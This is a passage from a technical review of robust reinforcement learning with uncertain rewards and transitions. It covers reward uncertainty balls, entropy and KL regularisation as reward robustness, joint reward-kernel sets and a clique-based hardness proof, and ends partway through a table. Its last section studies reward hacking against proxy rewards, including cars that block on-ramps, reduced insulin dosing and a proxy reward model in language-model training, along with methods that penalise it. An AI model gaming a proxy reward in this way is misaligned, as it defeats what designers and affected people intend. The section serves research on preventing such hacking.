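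The starting distribution p₀ appears in the flow constraints, and with a coupled reward set the best policy can still depend on it, as in the A and B example. A designer who wants a guarantee that one policy is optimal from every starting state needs a rectangular set, although such a policy may also exist for a coupled set.

### Observing rewards

Policies in this framework can't depend on the rewards they receive, which matters when the reward set is a short list of scenarios. Grand-Clément illustrates this using an MDP with one state and two actions. In one scenario the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped.

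With γ = 0.9, a policy that always takes the same action earns 10 in one scenario and 0 in the other, so it guarantees only 0. A policy that takes the first action with probability x guarantees 10 times the smaller of x and 1 − x. This is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 5. Remembering past states and actions can't improve on this, because there is only one state and the agent already knows what it did.

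A policy that sees its rewards can choose at random once, which earns 0.5 on average, and learn the scenario from the reward it receives. It then always takes the rewarded action, which adds 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Its expected total is 9.5 in either scenario, out of a possible 10.

As with the two kernels earlier, this advantage disappears if the designer makes the set convex by adding every mixture of the two scenarios. The adversary can then choose the reward function under which both actions give a reward of 0.5, and every policy has a return of exactly 5, whatever it observes. The same holds for any convex, compact set. Even a policy that knew r* in advance couldn't earn more than the robust value against it, so observing the rewards doesn't help.

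Adding the mixtures doesn't change the guarantee of a policy that can't see rewards, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set with or without mixtures of its members. The coin-flipping policy guarantees 5 either way. For a policy that can see rewards, adding the mixtures lowers the guarantee from 9.5 to 5. A designer with a short list of real candidates should therefore check whether rewards will be visible after deployment before adding mixtures of those candidates. Rewards often aren't visible then, for instance when people score a robot's behaviour only during training.

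### A reward ball and the visit penalty

A designer without a list of scenarios might instead put a ball around the nominal reward r̂. Gadot and colleagues study the set of all rewards whose total distance from r̂, over every state-action pair together, is at most α:

$$\mathcal{R}_p = \{\, r : \|r - \hat r\|_p \le \alpha \,\}, \qquad \|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_{s,a} |x(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For p = ∞, the norm is the largest single entry. When p is finite, the set is coupled, because a larger error at one pair leaves less for the others. The robust return has a simple formula:

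$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_p} R(\pi, r) = R(\pi, \hat r) - \alpha\, \|\mu_\pi\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

It comes from Hölder's inequality, which says that a change of size α in the p-norm can lower a sum with weights μ by at most α‖μ‖_q. The reward that reaches this limit is

$$r_{\text{worst}}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \alpha \left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\|\mu_\pi\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

With p = 2, the reward for each state-action pair falls in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair. With p = 1, the whole error is applied to the most visited pair, or split among the pairs that tie for most visited. With p = ∞, every reward falls by α, the uniform margin that adds no protection.

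Except at p = ∞, the penalty is smaller for a policy that spreads out its visits, because a mistake in any one reward then does less damage. Gadot and colleagues call this frequency regularisation (a regulariser is a term added to an objective to favour some solutions over others). Suppose p = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, so that a policy has 10 units of discounted time. The policy loses 10 if it spends all its time on one pair, 5 if it divides its time equally among 4 pairs, and 1 if it divides its time equally among 100.

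Rectangular balls give different penalties. In the table, μ(s) is the discounted time the policy spends in state s, and the radius of a rectangular set can vary by state-action pair or by state.

| Reward set | Loss in the worst case | What the penalty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | sum over pairs of μ(s, a) α(s, a) | avoiding pairs with a large radius |
| s-rectangular | sum over states of μ(s) α(s) ‖π(s, ·)‖_q | randomising among the actions at a state |
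| Coupled | α ‖μ‖_q | spreading visits over all states and actions |

With the same radius everywhere, the coupled loss is never greater than the s-rectangular loss, which is never greater than the sa-rectangular loss. This is just because the sa-rectangular set contains the s-rectangular set, which contains the coupled set. It doesn't show that coupled sets are better, since a designer who expects large errors at many states would need a larger radius for the coupled ball.

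The ball also weights errors at all pairs equally, although a designer may know some rewards much better than others. Gadot and colleagues extend the formula to weighted norms, in which an error at a well-measured pair counts more toward the radius. Every weight must be positive, because if a pair the policy visits had weight zero, the adversary could lower its reward without limit.

### A route through four cells

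A robot can reach its goal by crossing four cells, once each, for a nominal undiscounted return of 10. The reward in each cell could be up to 1 lower than estimated. The robot can instead take another job with a guaranteed return of 7.5.

If the errors are independent, all four cells can be bad at once. The route guarantees only 10 − 4 = 6, so the robust choice is the certain 7.5. If the cells share a total error of 1, the route guarantees 10 − 1 = 9 and the robot should take it. These are the cases p = ∞ and p = 1 of the formula with α = 1. The formula subtracts the sum of the four visits, which is 4, in the first case and the largest, which is 1, in the second. With p = 2, the route guarantees 8, so the robot should take it in that case too.

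If the nominal reward is right, the robot loses 2.5 in reward by using the independent set. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on why the rewards might be wrong. A single badly calibrated sensor could lower all four rewards together, and then 6 is a realistic worst case. If the estimates come from four separate surveys and at most one of them is likely to be far off, the shared total describes the problem better and the extra caution is unnecessary.

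With a shared total, the guarantee also depends on how the robot spreads its visits across cells. If another route has the same nominal return but spends all four steps in one cell, an error of 1 in that cell counts four times, and the route guarantees only 6. If the robot instead picks at random between two four-cell routes with no cells in common, it visits each of the eight cells half a time on average. The shared error can then lower its expected return by only 0.5, for a guarantee of 9.5. With independent errors, randomising doesn't help and the guarantee stays at 6.

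### Training against a coupled reward set

For a fixed policy, the visit penalty is easy to handle. Computing μ gives the worst-case reward, and ordinary policy evaluation with that reward gives the policy's worst-case value. Improving the policy is harder, because changing the action at one state changes the visits to other states and therefore the penalty there. Value iteration improves the action at each state separately, so it doesn't account for this effect.

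In a small MDP, one can solve the convex program over μ directly. For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues use policy gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its robust return. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, they prove that this method comes within ε of the best robust return in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, as in an ordinary MDP. In the comparable result they cite for uncertain kernels, the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε⁴. Their proof doesn't cover p = 1, where the return can have kinks at which the gradient is undefined.

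They first tested the method on random MDPs with 5, 10 or 15 states and 5 actions. For each of many radii, they trained one policy on a coupled ball with p = 2 and another on an s-rectangular set with the same radius at every state. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a Gaussian distribution with correlated errors across state-action pairs, and averaged each policy's return over the worst 5 per cent of the draws (its CVaR). The policies trained on the coupled set had higher CVaR and were less sensitive to the radius.

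This test favours the coupled set, however. Because the return is linear in the reward, Gaussian rewards produce Gaussian returns, and the average of the worst 5 per cent lies about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. If the errors were independent with the same standard deviation σ, this average would be R(π, r̂) − 2.06σ‖μ‖₂, which is what the coupled method maximises when α = 2.06σ. Correlations change the formula but still penalise μ as a whole with a single term. The experiment therefore shows that a coupled set is better when the errors have that form, but not how often they do. The listed settings also include only one random seed.

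The other experiments used two simulated control tasks. In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and in Ant, a four-legged robot must walk forward. Gadot and colleagues added a zone to each reward that penalized small accelerations in MountainCar and staying near the centre line in Ant. They trained on one width of the zone and tested on others, with 10 random seeds. They compared the robust method with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, and with domain randomization, which trained on many widths and so had information that the robust method lacked. The robust method did better than both when the test width was far from the training width.

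It also beat PPO on the training reward. Robustness can't explain this, because a robust policy can at best match the optimal policy for that reward. PPO had therefore not found the optimal policy, and the penalty must have helped training in some other way. Gadot and colleagues note that regularisation can improve average performance. This may also explain some of the advantage on the changed rewards.

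The method's printed update rule for estimating visits also has a problem. It moves the estimate for a state towards that of the state that follows it, whereas the flow constraints build the estimate from the states that come before. Suppose a process starts in one state, then moves to another and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the true discounted visits are 1 and 9, but the printed rule settles at 1 and 0, leaving the most visited state with no penalty. Unless the code differs from the printed rule, the MountainCar and Ant results don't test the penalty the theory describes. The experiments on random MDPs used a version based on the known kernel, so this problem need not affect them.

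### Entropy regularisation as reward robustness

Many developers already train policies with a regulariser, for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty sets. The most common one adds an entropy bonus to the reward at each step:

$$r(s,a) + \tau H(\pi(s,\cdot)), \qquad H(\pi(s,\cdot)) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log \pi(s,a)$$

The entropy H is largest when all actions are equally likely, and τ sets the strength of the bonus. Developers use the bonus to encourage exploration and stabilise training, but it can also be interpreted as robustness to changes in the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, showed that for any convex regulariser, the best regularised return equals the value of a problem in which an adversary changes the reward. The adversary has no fixed limit but incurs a penalty that grows with the change.

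Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, replaced the penalty with an explicit set of rewards. They proved that a policy's entropy-regularised return equals its worst return over that set. They also warned that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on, which seems to contradict the proof.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, explain why it isn't one. Let Δ(s, a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers a reward, so that a negative Δ is an increase. For plain entropy, the set contains the rewards that satisfy this constraint at every state:

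$$\sum_a \exp\!\big(\Delta(s,a)/\tau\big) \le 1$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so none can exceed 1, which means no Δ can be positive. The set therefore contains only reward increases. With two or more actions, it doesn't contain the original reward, because every term would be 1 and the sum would exceed 1. A guarantee over this set is of little use to someone who fears that the true reward is lower than the estimate.

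Brekelmans and colleagues solve this by measuring randomness relative to a reference policy π₀. Their regulariser is the KL divergence from π₀, and its set is defined by

$$\sum_a \pi_0(s,a)\, \exp\!\big(\Delta(s,a)/\tau\big) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } s$$

If π₀ chooses uniformly among A actions, the KL penalty differs from the entropy bonus only by the constant τ log A per step. This constant doesn't change which policy is best, so both regularisers lead to the same policy. Only their guarantees differ. The KL penalty guarantees a lower return, but its uncertainty set includes the original reward and some decreases from it.

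### Which rewards the KL set covers

The KL set is s-rectangular, and within each state the adversary has to balance reward decreases against increases. With two actions, a uniform reference and τ = 1, lowering one reward by 0.5 requires raising the other by at least 1.05. However much the other reward rises, the decrease stays below log 2, or about 0.69. In general, no reward can fall by as much as τ log(1/π₀(s, a)), provided the reference gives some probability to another action.

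For a given policy, the worst change in the set is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi_0(s,a)}$$

The adversary thus lowers the rewards of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the others. For a single decision with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, again with τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the best regularised policy takes the better action with probability 0.574. In the worst case, the adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.139 and raises the other's by 0.161, so both become 0.961 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

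Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid world, where the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the cell next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. Stronger regularisation makes the policy more random and enlarges the set of rewards it covers, but lowers the guaranteed return.

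The KL set can't contain a reward function that is lower than the nominal one for every action at some state, because the left side of the constraint would then exceed 1. This is a serious gap, because KL regularisation protects against misjudging one action relative to another in the same state but not against overrating a whole area. In the four-cell route, suppose the robot has only one action in each cell, which is to move forward. The set then allows no decreases in the cell rewards, so the route keeps its full nominal value of 10 under the regulariser, however unreliable those rewards are.

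The same penalty can also come from different uncertainty sets. Brekelmans and colleagues note that Derman, Geist and Mannor obtained the same regularised objective in 2021 from a smaller set with a different shape. The robust value is the same for both sets, but the larger one gives a stronger guarantee because it covers more rewards. Calling a regularised policy "reward robust" therefore means little without specifying the set.

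### Entropy over states

To protect against errors that affect a whole area, the regulariser has to depend on where the policy goes. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a bonus for the entropy of the states that a policy visits. Let d(s) be the share of discounted time spent in state s, let Δ(s) be the average fall in reward there under the policy, and let n be the number of states. For a budget ε, the set is

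$$\tau \log\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \exp\!\big(\Delta(s)/\tau\big)\Big) \le \varepsilon$$

The worst-case return per unit of discounted time is then the nominal return minus ε and minus a penalty of τ(log n − H(d)). This penalty is zero if the policy visits all states equally and grows as its visits become more concentrated.

Ashlag and colleagues prove that the set grows with τ. As τ approaches 0, the set allows a fall in reward of at most ε at each state, which is the independent case. As τ grows without limit, only the average fall over all states must be at most ε. If the building contains only the four cells of the route and ε = 1/4, the route's guarantee is 9 at both limits, because a fall of 1/4 in every cell lowers the total reward by as much as a fall of 1 in one cell.

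The average constraint resembles a shared total error, but it lets increases offset decreases. If we add a fifth cell that the robot never visits, the adversary can raise the reward there by 1,000 and so lower the rewards on the route by 1,000 in total. A very strong state-entropy bonus therefore pushes the policy to visit every state, including useless ones. The L1 ball in the four-cell example doesn't have this problem, because increases also count toward its radius.

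In one experiment, Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on an empty grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, then moved the goal to random places. They used the strongest regularisation that reduced nominal performance by less than 5 per cent, and tested each policy for 200 episodes across 25 seeds. Agents regularised with policy entropy succeeded more often than unregularised agents, and adding state entropy raised the success rate further, especially when the new goal was far from the old one. This fits the theory, but the experiment measured average success over random goals rather than success in the worst case. An agent that wanders over more of the grid will also find a moved goal more often.

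State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy, because the algorithm must infer it from a sample of visited states. In a robot pushing task, the robustness benefit became unreliable when the algorithm used only four trial runs for each estimate. Performance in the training environment hardly changed, so a developer who tested only there would not notice the loss. Randomness can also lower returns in the worst outcomes, even when the model is exactly right. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any regularisation strength, there are MDPs in which entropy regularisation lowers the CVaR of the return by an arbitrarily large amount.

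Regularisers of this kind can't fully solve the kernel problem. Ashlag and colleagues prove this using a reward that equals a constant c everywhere. The return is then c/(1 − γ) under every kernel, so the correct penalty for kernel uncertainty is zero. A penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel is the same for all rewards, so it would have to be zero for all of them. A regulariser that exactly matches a kernel uncertainty set must therefore also depend on the reward.

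## What happens when rewards and transitions are both uncertain?

When rewards and transitions are both uncertain, the designer has to decide whether errors in the two can occur together, and that decision can change the policy. The computation can also become harder, because the expected reward of a step depends on the probability of each transition multiplied by its reward, and both are uncertain.

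### Independent and linked errors

When rewards and transitions are both uncertain, the uncertainty set contains pairs (r, P) of a reward function and a transition kernel. In a product set, 𝒰 = ℛ × 𝒫, every reward function in ℛ can occur with every kernel in 𝒫. Other joint sets exclude some of these combinations.

On the ramp, the nominal success probability is 0.9 and the prize is 10, while the corridor always gives 7. Suppose the success probability could be as low as 0.8 and the prize as low as 8. If both can drop at once, the ramp's worst case is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the robot takes the corridor. If only one can drop at a time, the worst case is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so it takes the ramp.

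The lower success probability alone reduces the expected return by 1, and the smaller prize alone reduces it by 1.8. Together they reduce it by 2.6 rather than 2.8, because a failure forfeits less when the prize is smaller.

The right set depends on what causes the errors. A worn motor could make the robot fail more often and deliver late for a lower reward, so 6.4 would be a realistic worst case. If customers instead pay more on wet days, when the ramp is slippery, the product set includes a combination of frequent failures and low rewards that never occurs.

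*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) applies a similar idea across states. Parameters can deviate from their nominal values in any state, but only in a limited number of states. Because the limit is on the number of states, a single state's reward and transitions can both deviate. One of the paper's two versions remains tractable when both rewards and transitions are uncertain.

Grand-Clément describes an adaptive version for transition kernels, in which the adversary can deviate at most k times during a run. Adding the number of past deviations to the state makes dynamic programming work again, but the policy then needs that number as an input. Assuming that the number is available is a strong assumption, since a robot that slips usually has no way to detect whether the probability of slipping had changed or the slip happened by chance.

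### The effective set

A policy's expected return depends on the reward only through its average over next states:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, r(s,a,s')$$

Grand-Clément therefore replaces each pair (r, P) with (r̄, P) and calls the result the effective set. Every policy has the same return under both pairs. Compactness and s-rectangularity carry over from the original set to the effective set, but convexity may not.

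In his example, one action leads to either s₀ or s₁. In one model it always leads to s₀ and gives no reward, and in the other it always leads to s₁ and gives a reward of 1 for arriving there. Mixing the models with weight λ on the second makes both the probability of reaching s₁ and the reward for arriving there equal to λ, so the expected reward is λ². The mixtures form a straight line in the original set but a curve in the effective set, with points (λ², λ) giving the expected reward and the probability of reaching s₁. The midpoint between the curve's ends is (0.5, 0.5), but the equal mixture is at (0.25, 0.5).

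As a result, the worst case can lie strictly between the two models. Suppose that arriving in s₁ rather than s₀ also lowers the discounted future return by 1. The adversary's choice of λ then changes the total by λ² − λ, which is 0 under either original model but −0.25 at λ = 1/2. Checking only the two original models would miss this worst case. By contrast, when only the reward was uncertain, adding mixtures never changed the guarantee of a policy that couldn't see its rewards.

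### When the robust Bellman equation still works

If the effective set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, the robust Bellman equation needs only a small change:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(s,\cdot)}\ \min_{(\bar r, P)}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[\bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s')\Big]$$

The minimum is over the effective set. Grand-Clément proves that the order of play then makes no difference and that some stationary policy is optimal, even among policies with memory. A stationary policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it attains the maximum at every state.

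The reward uncertainty set now has to be rectangular too. The occupancy-measure method that allowed linked reward errors works only when the transition kernel is known, so the solution has to use state values instead, which require a separate worst case at each state.

If the uncertainty set is a product of sa-rectangular reward and kernel sets, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, even if the sets are not convex. Finding that policy can still be difficult. If each next state's reward has its own bounds, the adversary sets every reward to its lowest value, and only the usual kernel problem remains. But if the rewards for different next states depend on each other, the adversary has to minimise a sum of products of unknown probabilities and unknown rewards.

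### Why policy evaluation is hard in general

Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating one policy is NP-hard for general convex, s-rectangular joint sets. The proof uses the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains at least k points that are all directly connected to each other.

The corresponding MDP has a start state and one end state for each point in the network. There is only one action, and all rewards after the first step are 0. The adversary chooses the probability xⱼ of moving to each end state j. The reward for moving to j is minus the total probability that the adversary gave to j's neighbours in the network. If A is the matrix with a 1 for each connected pair of points and 0 elsewhere, the expected return is

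$$-\sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} x_j$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from x land on connected points, and the adversary maximizes it. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, its largest value is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. The adversary reaches this value by spreading the probability evenly over that clique. The worst-case return is therefore −2/3 if the largest clique has three points and −1/2 if it has two. A fast method for computing worst-case returns would also solve the clique problem quickly.

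The Hamiltonian cycle proof for kernels relied on constraints between states. Here only the start state is uncertain, so the set is s-rectangular, and the problem is hard because that state's rewards are linked to its transition probabilities. Grand-Clément believes the result is new and credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof.

### Rewards that do not depend on the next state

If the reward depends only on the current state and action, averaging over next states doesn't change it. The effective set is then the same as the original set, so it is convex whenever the original is. Grand-Clément notes that most papers on joint uncertainty assume that rewards take this form.

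The assumption is harmless in an ordinary MDP, because one can replace each reward with its expected value or add states that record the last transition. It is also harmless when the rewards are known and the kernel set is convex and s-rectangular, since r̄ is then linear in P. When the rewards are uncertain, however, the assumption can exclude important problems.

The ramp is one of them, because the robot receives the prize only if it reaches the top. A designer could add a state for the top of the ramp and give the prize there. This works if the two errors are independent. But if only one of them can happen, the constraint links two states and the set is no longer rectangular. The robust Bellman equation would treat the states separately and give the ramp a value of 6.4 instead of 7.2. The effective set avoids this problem by keeping both errors at the original state.

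### Robustness as two penalties

For some joint sets, a formula can replace the adversary's minimisation. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, studied rewards that do not depend on the next state, with independent errors in a ball around the nominal reward and another around the nominal kernel. Let α(s) be the reward radius at state s and β(s) the kernel radius. With Euclidean norms, the robust value of a policy satisfies

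$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s,a,s')\, v(s')\Big] - \alpha(s)\,\|\pi(s,\cdot)\| - \gamma\,\beta(s)\,\|v\|\,\|\pi(s,\cdot)\|$$

The α term, the s-rectangular reward penalty from the previous section, depends only on the policy. The β term also depends on the value function, because if the adversary changes the probability of reaching s′ after action a, the effect on the return is proportional to π(s, a) v(s′). The vector of all these products has norm ‖π(s, ·)‖ ‖v‖, which gives the penalty.

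The dependence on v also accounts for the interaction between the two errors. If reaching the top of the ramp is worth 10, lowering the success probability by 0.1 reduces the expected return by 1. If a reward error has already reduced that value to 8, the same change in probability reduces the expected return by only 0.8.

The formula is simple partly because the ball includes changes that don't produce a valid kernel. The changes in probability don't have to add up to zero, so the adversary can make probability disappear. At the junction from earlier, driving on leads to corridors worth 10, 6 and 0. With β = 0.1 and counting only these three states, the penalty before discounting is 0.1 × √136, or about 1.17. If the probabilities must still add up to 1, the worst loss is only about 0.71. Adding 100 to every corridor's value leaves that loss at 0.71 but raises the penalty to about 18.3. Derman,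 Men and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in the extended version of the work, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, that restricting the set to valid kernels gives less conservative policies but requires more computation.

Their proof that the method finds an optimal policy also limits the kernel radius in two ways. First, the radius must be below (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. This is about 0.011 for γ = 0.9 and 100 states. The second limit is the minimum of a matrix expression. Derman and colleagues don't interpret this minimum, but it equals the smallest nominal transition probability out of the state. In a grid world, where a robot can't jump to a distant cell, that probability is zero, so the proof doesn't cover any kernel uncertainty.

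The method is much faster than solving a minimisation problem at every update. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for the standard robust method and 0.008 seconds for ordinary evaluation. The two robust methods gave the same value. Specialised algorithms for some kinds of ball would probably narrow the difference in speed between them.

Derman and colleagues also trained neural networks on three simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each, and then tested them under changed physical parameters such as gravity. Their method was about as robust as the standard robust method, and in most tests both were more robust than ordinary training. These tests changed only the dynamics, so they don't measure protection against reward errors.

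### Monte-Carlo planning with two radii

The methods so far compute a policy for every state in advance. Monte-Carlo tree search instead plans from the current state by simulating many possible futures and storing the results in a tree. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues add a worst case to this search, with a radius ρ_R for reward distributions and another, ρ_T, for transitions. Each simulated run of their algorithm, Robust-Power-UCT, works as follows:

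1. At each state in the tree, the algorithm takes the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried.
2. It samples a reward and a next state from the nominal simulator. When it reaches a new state or the maximum depth, it estimates the remaining return by running a simple default policy.
3. It updates its record of how often each reward and next state followed the action, then recalculates the action's value:

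$$Q(s,a) = \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\text{reward}] + \gamma\, \min_{p}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s')$$

4. It sets the state's value V(s) to a power mean of its action values, weighted by how often it tried each action. A higher power gives more weight to the better actions.

Here ν ranges over reward distributions within ρ_R of the recorded one, and p over next-state distributions within ρ_T. The two minimisations are separate because the uncertainty set is a product and the reward does not depend on the next state. The algorithm therefore can't represent a rule that only one of the two errors can happen.

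The reward radius may also affect the policy less than it seems to. Suppose every reward is a fixed non-negative number and all state-action pairs share a total variation radius ρ_R. The adversary can then replace each reward with 0 with probability ρ_R. This multiplies every expected reward by 1 − ρ_R, so the ranking of policies does not change. A shared radius of this kind can change the policy only if some rewards are random.

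Dam and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the error in the expected value estimate at the root shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n after n simulated runs, the same rate as ordinary tree search. They couldn't determine how the constant in this bound depends on the number of states, the number of actions or the depth of the tree. The guarantee applies to the robust value of the search tree, which uses the default policy's values at the maximum depth, so it doesn't cover the worst case beyond that depth.

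Dam and colleagues varied only the transitions in their experiments, with ρ_T = 0.5 in the main comparisons and 100 random seeds. In one experiment, a gambler starts with 5 units and bets until reaching 10 or losing everything. When the planner assumed too high a chance of winning each bet, the robust versions had steadier success rates than ordinary search. They explain that ordinary search bets everything at once, while robust search makes smaller bets.

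This explanation seems to be the wrong way round. If the chance of winning each bet is 0.6, betting all 5 units at once succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and betting one unit at a time succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.4, the figures are 40 per cent and about 12 per cent. A planner that assumes 0.6 should therefore make small bets, and one that plans for a worst case of 0.4 should bet everything at once.

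In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid while avoiding holes. The table gives success rates when the planner assumed a slip probability of 0.3.

| Method | Actual slip probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Robust, total variation | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Robust, chi-squared | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| Robust, Wasserstein | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The chi-squared and Wasserstein versions did much better than ordinary search even at a slip probability of 0.3, where the planner's model was correct. As in the earlier comparison with PPO, robustness can't explain this, so ordinary search must have failed to find a good policy in its 4,000 simulated runs. It did far better when it wrongly assumed no slipping, succeeding 71 per cent of the time at the same actual slip probability. The table therefore probably reflects the quality of the search more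 than protection against model error.

None of the three experiments tested the reward radius. The last one, on when to exercise a financial option, is presented as a test of "reward robustness", but its uncertain quantity was the probability that the price rises, which is part of the transition kernel.

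## Can a reward uncertainty set protect against a wrongly specified objective?

A reward uncertainty set can protect against a wrongly specified objective if it contains the reward the designer wants, but this is hard to ensure when that reward is unknown. Most reward sets so far have allowed limited errors around an estimate. A wrongly specified objective may be almost right in ordinary situations but very wrong in the unusual ones that training can lead to. The set therefore needs a different assumption about how the specified reward relates to the intended one.

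### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Designers often train on a proxy, a reward that is easier to write down or measure than the goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy trained on average speed made the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

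In reward hacking, a policy does well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define it relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

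An ordinary ball around the proxy reward does not suit this problem. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the proxy can be wrong about that behavior by any amount and still appear accurate on ordinary traffic. A bound that allowed such a large error at every state would be too loose to be useful.

### The set of correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this definition into an uncertainty set. They rescale the proxy R̂ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's visits. The set contains every reward R that has the same mean and standard deviation and whose correlation with R̂ is r. Choosing a different mean and standard deviation would shift and scale every policy's worst case in the same way, so the best policy would stay the same.

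Every reward in the set has the form

$$R = r\,\hat R + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; Z$$

where Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with R̂ over the reference policy's visits. The adversary's only choice is Z.

Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the policy π spends on a pair, and d_ref(s, a) the reference policy's share. The worst case depends on two numbers, the policy's average proxy reward m and the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of visits:

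$$m = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\hat R(s,a), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)^2}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

The divergence is 0 if the visits are identical and grows quickly when the policy spends time where the reference policy rarely goes. The lowest average that the adversary can give Z is −√(χ² − m²), so the worst-case return per unit of discounted time is

$$\min_R R(\pi, R) = r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

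The m² appears because Z is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the adversary can't exploit the part of the change in visits that follows the proxy.

The penalty has weight √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy reward. This is about 0.48 at r = 0.9 and 2.3 at r = 0.4, so a weaker proxy keeps the policy's visits closer to those of the reference policy. As with the coupled balls earlier, the objective is concave in the occupancy measure.

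Suppose a robot chooses once among three routes, and the reference policy takes each one a third of the time. If r = 0.4, only two rewards satisfy all the constraints.

| Route | Proxy reward | One possible true reward | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.22 | −1.14 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 1.30 | −1.30 |
| C | 1.22 | −0.16 | 1.14 |

The reference policy earns 0 under both rewards. Always taking C, which is best for the proxy, guarantees −0.16. Taking C two thirds of the time and B one third earns 0.33 under both rewards, and no other policy guarantees as much. At r = 0.9, always taking C guarantees 0.79 and the mixture guarantees 0.73, so the robust policy is also the best one for the proxy.

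### Comparison with ORPO

Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed a chi-squared penalty. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the following on the same scale:

$$m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

ORPO's penalty comes from a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, whereas Liu and colleagues compute the exact worst case. The penalty's weight is only 0.92 at r = 0.4 and never exceeds 1, however weak the proxy.

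The two methods nevertheless agree on which policies are certain to beat the reference policy, because both expressions are positive exactly when m is greater than √(1 − r²) √χ². In the example, always taking C meets this condition when r is above 0.5. The methods differ only in how they rank policies, so the exact worst case gives a tighter guarantee but doesn't certify any additional policy as safe from hacking.

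Penalising changes in state-action visits also works better than penalising changes in actions, which is the usual practice in training language models. In a simulation where a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, the proxy measures monetary cost. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the distribution of actions, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. The reference policy had a true reward of −72,600, and a policy trained on the proxy with no penalty had −599,000. The best chi-squared penalty on actions gave −74,800, and a chi-squared penalty on state-action visits gave −47,600.

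These are medians over five random seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer with only a proxy reward couldn't do.

### Tests in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their method, Max-Min, on the same five tasks:

- **Traffic:** the proxy replaces commute time with speed.
- **Pandemic:** a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
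- **Glucose:** the proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the risk to health.
- **Tomato:** a robot waters plants in a grid, and the proxy gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **Language model:** a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

Higher numbers are better throughout the table. True rewards are on each task's own scale, with glucose rewards in thousands. Worst-case rewards are rescaled so that the reference policy scores 0.

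| Task | r | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63.3 |
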